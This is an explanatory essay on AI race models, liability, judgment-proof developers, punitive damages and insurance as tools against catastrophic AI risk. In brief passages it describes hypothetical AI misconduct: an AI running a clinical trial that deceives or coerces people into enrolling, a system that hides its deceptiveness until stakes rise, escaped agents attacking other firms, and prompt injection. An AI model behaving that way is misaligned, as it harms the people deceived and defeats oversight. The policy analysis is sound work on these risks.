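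Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential early model of an AI race in 2016, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. The model also includes "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing. If enmity is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if enmity is 0.4, a rival's victory is 40% as bad.

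Suppose every team knows every team's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.3, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that slim chance of a good outcome to certain defeat. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken, because its rival would rather lose to that system than win with a more dangerous one. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

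The model has no outsiders and no damages, but a fine is easy to add. Suppose enmity is 1 and a winner that causes a disaster must pay a fine equal to the value of winning. The second team would then lose money on average if it won with a safety level below 0.5. The leader could therefore raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.7 before its rival had any reason to overtake it. This assumes that, after a disaster, the winner can still pay the fine and someone is left to collect it.

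*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes two players close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people can). The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but if it isn't, both suffer equally.

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 1,000. The first to deploy expects 90 − 100 − 10, a loss of 20. The other player expects to lose 100, because it faces the same risk of disaster but gets no prize. Both would therefore rather deploy first, even though they expect to lose by it. Making the disaster ten times worse does not change this, because it lowers both figures by 900 and deploying first is still better by 80. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

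Liability can help here because only the player that deploys has to pay. In this example, damages of 800 after a disaster would be enough, since a 10% chance of paying 800 cancels out the advantage of 80. Tan's general answer is to set damages at twice each player's loss from a disaster, or 2,000 here. Neither player would then deploy until the prize was large enough to justify the risk to both of them. But the model leaves out everyone else's losses, and counting them would make the damages far larger.

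Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability is most useful for disasters that are severe but survivable. Smaller damages would still deter some deployments. Because nobody may be left to collect damages after the worst disasters, Tan suggests that developers set money aside beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's equations, however, the developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe. In the example, a developer certain to forfeit 200 would be as reluctant to deploy as one with a 10% chance of owing 2,000. A deposit could therefore be much smaller than Tan's rule implies.

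Developers may also think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose each player in the example believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's only 85%. The damages needed to deter it rise from 800 to 1,300, because it now sees deploying first as a way to protect the world. This motive grows stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first.

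In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting also reduces the danger. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research has made safe. It could then strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. A leader that pauses therefore makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then want to pause too.

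Whether the firms race depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they can restrain themselves, and unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, as with full liability in the two-firm game. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by first slowing down until its rival catches up, so the race continues even though the difference is only 1.5%.

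The firms in this model pay no damages and care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took society's losses into account, and liability is one way to make them do so. Liability would probably add the most restraint where an accident would be terrible for outsiders but survivable for the developer, such as an attack by escaped agents on other companies. In those cases, the developer fears least for its own future and is more likely to survive to pay damages.

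The two models differ on whether firms should know about their rivals' progress. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more information could make a disaster more likely. Their teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by cutting its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, and the threat of a renewed race helps restrain both. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secret racing gives a firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At middling levels of risk, firms keep holding back only if such cheating is detected soon enough. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so the second model seems closer to their situation, although a final sprint might look more like the first.

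### Separating the prize from the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three developers compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all their businesses. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

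Gan sets up the model so that the three racing developers spend half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rule gave all three the same research budget, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

Developers in this model race mainly because each wants to win the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger that its research creates for all three. Gan removes these reasons one at a time. Full liability is closest to the case in which each developer counts all the danger it adds, as if it had to compensate the other two. As in Tan's model, the public's losses don't count. The table also shows a version in which racing carries a 25% risk. Two of its figures are calculated from the shares of the gap that Gan reports.

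| | Risk of catastrophe, dangerous version | Risk of catastrophe, milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 25% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| Speed does not help to win the prize | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule for all three | 6% | 4% |

If developers have to count all the danger they add, the risk falls by more than half in both versions. In the dangerous version, a 33% chance of catastrophe remains because the developers still want to win. The same desire to win pushed the threshold above 100% in the two-firm game. In the milder version, making developers count the danger does slightly more good than removing the contest.

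The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set how much finishing early improves a developer's odds so that racing developers would spend exactly half their computing power on research. Under that assumption, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan acknowledges that this assumption largely determines how much of the incentive to race comes from the prize. The general point that the two motives reinforce each other is more robust, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs only a third as much reason to hurry.

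Gan also finds that developers may respond to better safety by going faster. If all three had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Liability could also speed developers up if they responded to it mainly by doing more safety research. They would still be safer than before, but less so than if they had not sped up.

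### When customers pay the damages

A developer that expects to pay damages may simply charge its customers more. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. Both the developer and the businesses can spend money to make the chatbot safer, and they bargain over the fee for using the model.

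Suppose a travel agency pays $50,000 a year for the developer's AI model and expects to lose another $10,000 a year because its chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. A new law then makes the developer pay for these mistakes. In Tsoy's model, the fee rises to $60,000, and both companies make the same profit and spend the same amount on safety as before, because they had already taken the $10,000 into account when they agreed on the original fee.

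If this is right, lawmakers may achieve little by moving existing liability from the businesses that use AI to the companies that build it. But this holds only if both sides understand the risk and can bargain over safety as well as price. A small start-up that uses a model may not know how often it fails. The start-up may also be unable to pay for the harm, in which case making the developer liable gives victims money they would not otherwise have received.

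Tsoy finds that making companies liable for harm that nobody previously had to pay for gives them more reason to prevent accidents, but also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they gain from investing in it. Safety spending goes up if it can prevent most of the accidents, and may go down if many of them would happen anyway. Tsoy covers everyday failures such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophes.

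Liability can still slow a race when developers pass its cost on to customers. A reckless developer that has to charge more than a careful one loses customers. Higher prices weaken liability more if the winner has no serious competitors left. In the two-firm game, mutual care is stable only if the winner bears at least 78% of the harm, so if a winner that owed full damages could recover more than 22% of them through higher prices, both firms would race again. A developer that charges everyone a little more to cover an average level of risk keeps more of its incentive to be careful, because it still saves money by being safer than average.

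### How people and AI models play race games

No one has been able to observe how developers respond to full liability, but researchers have run simple races in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

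The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they tied. But a winner who had taken risks might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen unsafe development every time, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

The researchers found no significant difference between the choices of the 60% and 90% groups, although they had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher. People's general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either. A rival's last choice mattered much more. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks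 than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns are less certain than results predicted in advance.

This result does not show that penalties are unimportant, because the rules made occasional risk-taking very attractive even in the 90% group. If both players always choose safe development in a nine-round race, each earns 9 from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice against such a rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs, which has only a 10% chance. The expected payoff is about 99, only slightly less than the 103 or so in the 60% group. A heavy penalty for constant recklessness may do little to deter a single unsafe choice if a tiny lead is enough to win the whole prize.

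The players' sensitivity to their rivals fits the two-firm game with full liability, in which the best choice depends on what the other firm will do. It suggests that damages might work better if developers could also see that their competitors were being careful. However, volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how company boards would behave, since boards have lawyers, investors and months to decide.

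*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The level of risk best predicted the choices of two of the Gemini models, while Claude Sonnet 5 responded most to its opponent's last move and GPT-5-nano to the gap between the players.

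A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicted unsafe play 99% of the time in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and only 2% in the 90% group. Neither people nor AI models behaved much like this. Some AI models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but could work out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results from such models are therefore weak evidence about how anyone responds to risk.

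In both experiments, players who suffered a setback lost only what they had earned in the game and never had to compensate anyone else. Under real liability, a developer could lose much more than it gained from the race if it had other money to pay with.

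## Harms larger than the company that caused them can pay

If a delivery firm worth $1 million causes $5 million of injuries, its victims may win the whole sum in court but will collect only a fifth of it. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. This also makes accidents more likely, because the firm has less reason to prevent an accident that will cost it $1 million than one that will cost it $5 million.

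### Why a firm with little to lose takes little care

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gave the standard version of the argument. Shavell assumes that precautions are costly but make accidents less likely, and that people compare the cost of a precaution with what it saves them in expected damages. Because nobody can pay more than they own, someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, and will take too little care.

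*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives an example in which a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. The accident would do 100 of harm, so the precaution prevents 5 of expected harm and is well worth taking. But people who are held liable can lose only what they own. Someone with assets of 50 saves 2.5 by taking the precaution, which is just enough to justify it, while someone with assets of 20 saves only 1 and doesn't take it.

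People who can't pay for the harm they cause also do too many dangerous things. Shavell imagines a power company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it would bear only the first $100 million. People who can't pay in full also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

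The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because someone who takes reasonable care owes nothing. In the example, the person with assets of 20 would expect to pay 3 if careless and nothing if careful, so spending 2.49 on the precaution is worthwhile. As in the two-firm game, this depends on whether courts can recognise reasonable care.

### How the race returns

In the two-firm game, the winner earned 100 and might cause 400 of harm. When the winner had to pay for all of that harm, two careful firms had no reason to become careless. The table shows what happens when the winner's assets, including its winnings, cover only part of the damages.

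| Most the winner can pay | Both careful: each firm expects | One fast, one careful: the fast firm expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 66 |
| 200 | 48 | 57 |
| 300 | 47 | 48 |
| 400 | 46 | 39 |

If the winner can pay at most 200, a firm does better by hurrying whether its rival is careful or fast. With a careful rival, it expects 57 if it hurries and 48 if it doesn't. Both firms therefore race, as they did when the winner paid only a fifth of the harm.

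Mutual care is stable only if the winner can pay at least 312.5, more than three times the value of winning. A firm that could pay only 200 would behave the same even if the possible harm rose from 400 to 4,000.

A single poor competitor can restart the race. Suppose one firm can pay 400 in damages and the other only 100. The poor firm does better by hurrying, no matter what its rival does. The rich firm knows this and hurries too, because even a firm that pays in full does slightly better by hurrying against a fast rival.

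### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence of this problem comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large drillers responded. Large drillers could already pay for most accidents, so the law should have affected them less.

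Small drillers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that drilling may have done more harm than good. Shavell's argument predicts these results, since firms that could not pay had been both too careless and too active. However, insurers had long experience with oil wells, and none has comparable experience with frontier AI.

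The amount of cover also matters. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought only $281 million in bonds, which guarantee money for the clean-up, although they put their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion. Cleaning up all their wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, of which the bonds would cover less than 3%. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies went bankrupt in Texas in one year. The state bases the size of a company's bond on its number of wells, so a careless driller may not have to post a larger bond than a careful one.

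### Whether AI developers could pay

Trout, the researcher at an AI insurer, once thought that developers had much the same problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) lists their inability to pay as one of the main reasons for making them buy insurance. A year later, Trout looked at the companies' finances and concluded, with some surprise, that other problems mattered more.

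The later article examines whether each developer could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that Trout thought any company could insure against. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Most of the start-ups probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the accident scared them away. xAI looked safer, partly because it had Elon Musk behind it, but that is a weak reason because shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

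Anthropic's financial position has changed enormously since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A $20 billion bill would take about 15% of that. Anthropic was one of the companies whose result on Trout's test was doubtful in 2025, and it now clearly passes.

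But that money isn't reserved for victims. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim money too. If victims were owed $200 billion, suppliers claimed another $200 billion, and everyone shared the $131 billion in proportion to their claims, the victims would get about a third of what they were owed. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would normally be paid before the victims.

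Insurance may not add much to what a company can pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' legal costs without limit, and its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

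So the largest developers could probably pay for a bad cyberattack, while smaller ones could not. A pandemic could cost far more. A summary of Friedman's proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If an AI system helped somebody release a similar virus, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 1% of the damage.

Trout and Weil disagree partly because they are considering different disasters. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could plausibly cover it. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes whose victims no company could compensate. Suppose a developer with $131 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $16 trillion one. It could pay in full for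 ten out of every eleven accidents, on average. But it would expect to pay only about $230 million a year, or 1.4% of the $16.1 billion in expected annual harm. If the larger disaster is anywhere near that likely, Weil is right to give the problem more weight.

### When falling behind is the bigger fear

When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose the profits it would have made later as well as what it owns today. Shavell's argument assumes that they lose only what it owns today. Trout describes a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms want to survive to earn those later profits. In the model, spending money on safety makes a firm less likely to be bankrupted by having to pay for an accident, but more likely to fail because its business does badly.

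If an accident is the main threat to a firm's survival, the firm takes more care, sometimes too much. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than Shavell's argument predicts. Trout cites studies that found worse safety among firms with low profit margins, including airlines, though a shortage of cash could also explain this.

Both effects can appear in the two-firm game. If the winner can pay at most 200 and bankruptcy also destroys 150 of future profits, a lone fast firm expects 43.5 and two careful firms expect 46.5 each, so mutual care is stable again. If instead the winner can pay for all 400 of the harm, but the loser goes out of business at a further cost of 50, two careful firms expect 21 each and a lone fast firm expects 26.5, so the fear of losing restarts the race even though the winner would pay for all the harm.

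It is hard to say which fear is stronger at the leading developers. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a few bad months. However, Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Commitments of $800 billion also make slow growth more dangerous for the company. A smaller developer that depends on its next round of investment probably worries even more about falling behind.

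### Disasters nobody could pay for

In Noema, Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed two million instead.

The extreme case is human extinction, which would leave no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The owners would die too, but that might not deter them from deploying. The players in Tan's model deployed despite the prospect of a shared disaster because they expected a rival to deploy anyway.

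Trout (2024) observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government could not pay either. Charging developers can discourage them from taking such risks only if they pay before the disaster happens.

### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe, the developer should pay for that risk even though the catastrophe didn't happen. The developer would pay through punitive damages, which courts usually award to punish outrageous behaviour.

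In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people in a way that did limited damage. Weil would give each patient punitive damages of

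*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. *C*ₚ is the patient's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total harm for which victims can get compensation. *E*ₚ measures how closely the patient's type of injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average for all the injuries. If precautions that halved the injuries would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.

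Weil supposes that the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. If the patients lost $50 million in total and their injuries were all equally connected to the risk of extinction, a patient who lost $1 million would receive a fiftieth of the $80 billion, or $1.6 billion. The developer would pay the whole $80 billion once all the patients had sued.

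A developer that halved the risk of extinction would save $40 billion in punitive damages, even if just as many patients fell ill. One that only made the trial a little safer would pay less compensation but the same punitive damages. This gives developers a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk.

Proving the risk would be difficult. Weil suggests testing the model to estimate the chance that it can cause a particular catastrophe, and the chance that it would do so if it could. For example, a 1% chance of the first and a one-in-10,000 chance of the second multiply to one in a million. But experts could easily disagree about whether the second chance is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, which would change the damages from $80 billion to $800 billion. Trout expects courts' estimates to be erratic, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

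The sums could also exceed what developers can pay. At these values, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover an extinction risk of only about one in 600,000. The $80 billion is enough only if an accident like the drug trial was certain to happen. If the chance was 10%, then when the developer released the system, it would have expected to pay only $8 billion, and the court would have to award $800 billion to make it expect the full $80 billion. Weil's formula allows for this by dividing by the harm the developer should have expected, but Weil also suggests in the same article using the harm the system actually did, which would leave the damages too low.

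American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable. The patient in the example would get 1,600 times the compensation. The Court also ruled in 2007 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's damages are mostly for the danger to everyone else. Trout thinks the proposal would require a major change to all of tort law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, Weil accepts that the recommendations are controversial but says most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals are politically feasible.

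Some people will find it unfair for a patient to become a billionaire over a $1 million injury, or for a company to pay for an extinction that never happened. The state could resolve the first complaint by keeping most of the money. The second is less convincing than it sounds, because courts fine drunk drivers for the danger they create even when they get home safely. But a drunk driver's fine doesn't depend on whether they scratched a parked car on the way, whereas Weil's damages depend on a smaller accident happening first.

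A catastrophe may happen without a smaller accident first. Weil acknowledged in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that the method works less well for dangers that are unlikely to produce a warning. Developers could also remove the warnings without removing the danger. They might train a system never to deceive patients in a drug trial, but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil conceded this in a comment on the same summary, and replied that courts should give a lot of weight to how closely each injury is connected to the catastrophe. That helps only if there is a lawsuit, and there won't be one if the developer prevents every small accident.

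Weil also accepts that liability cannot sensibly make one developer pay for harm caused by its rivals speeding up in response. Even perfectly calculated punitive damages would therefore not cover part of the harm from racing.

### Getting the money in place beforehand

Simpler remedies exist for accidents that someone could pay for. The government can require a company to own a minimum amount before it does anything dangerous, to buy insurance, or to post a bond. A bond works much like a minimum-asset rule if the company puts up its own money, and more like insurance if it pays another firm to guarantee the sum. The advantage of setting money aside in a bond is that the company can't spend it or promise it to lenders before an accident.

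Shavell compares the first two. Suppose a power company with $200 million in assets could cause a $1 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $6 million a year would reduce the annual chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year, so the company ought to buy it.

| Rule | What the safeguard saves the company each year | Does the company buy it? |
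|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | No |
| It must own at least $1 billion | $10 million, if it can raise the money | Yes |
| It must insure for $1 billion, and the insurer can see the safeguard | $10 million in lower premiums | Yes |
| It must insure for $1 billion, and the insurer cannot see the safeguard | Nothing | No |

In the last case, insurance makes things worse, because the company would not pay $1 million for the safeguard, although it would have without insurance. A minimum-asset rule avoids this problem, though it keeps out companies that could afford the average cost of their accidents but not the worst one. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000. A rule requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets could shut the plant even if it was well worth running.

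Requiring every frontier developer to hold at least $100 billion in assets would keep out the poor competitors that can restart a race. It would also protect the richest companies from competition. Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum assets to insurance because they think financial distress makes firms careless. Trout objects that a company near the minimum would have a new reason to fear a bad year, since it might have to close.

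Compulsory insurance suits smaller developers better, but it would do little to increase what the largest ones could pay. If Trout is right that $20 billion is about the most anyone can insure, full cover would raise Anthropic's ability to pay from $131 billion to $151 billion at best. A policy that paid the first $20 billion would cover losses the company could already afford, and might make it less careful to avoid them. Weil would prefer insurance that starts only after the company has run out of money. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed requiring more insurance as models become more dangerous, alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

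Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company that controls the business, and threatening managers with prison. Both can influence a company that has little money to lose. Safety regulation can too, if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

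## Whether insurers make their customers safer

In Shavell's example, compulsory insurance led the power company to buy its safeguard only if the insurer could see the safeguard. So the case for insuring AI developers depends heavily on what insurers notice about their customers and how they respond.

In regulation by insurance, insurers reduce harm through prices, conditions, inspections and research. This makes customers safer overall only if it outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once they are insured. Suppose a thousand uninsured warehouses have ten fires a year, and their owners buy insurance and become careless enough to cause three more. If the insurer then prevents four fires by requiring sprinklers, there are nine a year, and insurance has made the warehouses safer. If it prevents only two, there are eleven, and insurance has made them less safe even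 though the insurer does prevent some fires.

### The insurer's tools

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of their article, explains why insurers would want to. Once a customer has paid the premium, every accident the customer avoids saves the insurer money. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can also cut its prices and win customers. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, which government agencies usually don't.

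Insurers' main tool is the risk-rated premium, a price that is higher for customers who behave more dangerously. Car insurers often take 20% off for a hidden transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. These transmitters also deter thieves from stealing other cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many of those cars but not the owner who installs the transmitter. A discount also leaves the choice to the customer, so the people who take a precaution are those who can do so cheaply. Many premiums depend on past claims, but no AI developer has a record of catastrophes, so an insurer would have to judge how a developer behaves now.

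Deductibles are another tool insurers can use. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers regulate much, regard them as an absence of insurance rather than a way of regulating. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour considerably. This is more plausible for a household than for Anthropic, to which a $10 million deductible would matter little.

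Insurers can also set conditions. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, where users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to follow. An insurer can refuse to pay a customer who broke the conditions or lied on the application. The conditions are cheap to enforce this way, because the insurer only has to investigate customers who make claims. But if the company can't pay its victims itself, they also lose out when the insurer refuses.

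Inspection lets insurers find problems before an accident. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how a landfill is built and advise the owner on improving it. Some car insurers offer drivers a chance at a discount if they agree to monitoring. Trout cites a study in which the drivers who agreed were already safer than others, and then became 30% safer. An insurer could similarly test a developer's models or check how it contains its agents, if the developer gave it access.

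The harshest tool insurers have is refusing cover. Where the law requires insurance, a company that no insurer will accept has to stop operating, as it would if it lost a licence.

Insurers sometimes do safety research themselves. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers founded in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. The institute crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, which help buyers choose and push manufacturers to improve their designs. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. No individual driver would pay for a crash-test laboratory, and buyers might not trust one owned by a manufacturer. But insurers that together had about 80% of the market could share the cost and keep much of the savings.

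Trout and his co-authors, two of whom founded an AI insurance company, say that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. It probably did, but more than half the century had passed before the institute opened, and roads, seat belts and medicine also improved.

### Why insurers may do little

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue the opposite, that most of these tools only limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. If coverage led to three extra warehouse fires and the insurer's tools prevented two, there would still be one more fire than without insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that such critics have a point. Trout thinks insurance can make companies safer than they would be without it only where they were already taking too little care before they bought it.

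Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers can profit from making their customers safer. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million to discover that a cheap valve prevents explosions, and persuades its customers to fit one. A rival that spent nothing on the research can now offer those customers a lower premium, and some customers may feel safe enough to stop buying insurance. Trout agrees that cooperation like that of the car insurers is the exception.

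Avraham and Porat (2023) make a more cynical version of this objection in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need the risk of accidents to persist. If nothing ever burned down, nobody would buy fire insurance. Compulsory insurance reduces this worry, because even very safe customers would have to keep buying it.

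A liability insurer also pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim, so it may get more value from a good lawyer than from a safety engineer. Trout mentions research which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating staff fairly. Insurers have less room to do this when liability is clear. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although others were also trying to make factories safer.

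### What happened when polluters bought insurance

Underground fuel tanks can leak into water supplies, and cleaning up is expensive. Some American states used to pay for clean-ups from a public fund that did not charge owners according to their risk, so the owner of a rusty old tank had little reason to replace it. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks at individual sites over 14 years, during which the payment arrangements changed.

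Ending a state fund for tank leaks and leaving tank owners to buy private insurance reduced costly leaks by more than 20%. Yin and colleagues estimated that in one state this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million, or very roughly $130,000 a leak. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked.

This is good evidence that the way an insurer sets its prices affects safety. But the owners had generous cover both before and after the change, so the study compares insurance that charges for risk with insurance that doesn't. It is weaker evidence on whether either is better than no insurance. The Texas drilling law, which improved small drillers' records, is a closer test of that question. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, likewise argue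 that insurance can influence small tank owners when fines do not, because the owners can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

Studies of pollution insurance in China are less encouraging. Insurance policies for polluters spread across the country gradually, so Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, could compare how firms changed when the insurance arrived with how other firms changed over the same period. Firms put significantly less effort into treating polluted water once the policies applied to them. The effect was weaker where regulators supervised firms strictly.

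*Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, examines a Shenzhen law that required electroplating and circuit-board firms to buy insurance. It compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city without such a law. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%, which implies a drop from about 0.67 to 0.19.

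But only about half the firms obeyed the law and bought insurance, and they committed about 0.09 more violations a year than the rest. Cassidy and her co-authors think moral hazard is a likelier explanation than dirtier firms choosing to insure. The uninsured firms also improved, perhaps because they expected insurers to look at their records when they eventually bought insurance. If so, the prospect of a risk-rated premium made firms cleaner, and having insurance undid some of that improvement.

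Trout thinks environmental studies as a whole fit a pattern in which insurance helps when pollution is rare and severe, but does little good, or some harm, when it is frequent and minor. The fuel tanks are an awkward example of rare and severe pollution, because there were thousands of leaks at about $130,000 each, and Trout elsewhere defines a catastrophe as an accident that costs more than $100 million.

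### The record of cyber insurance

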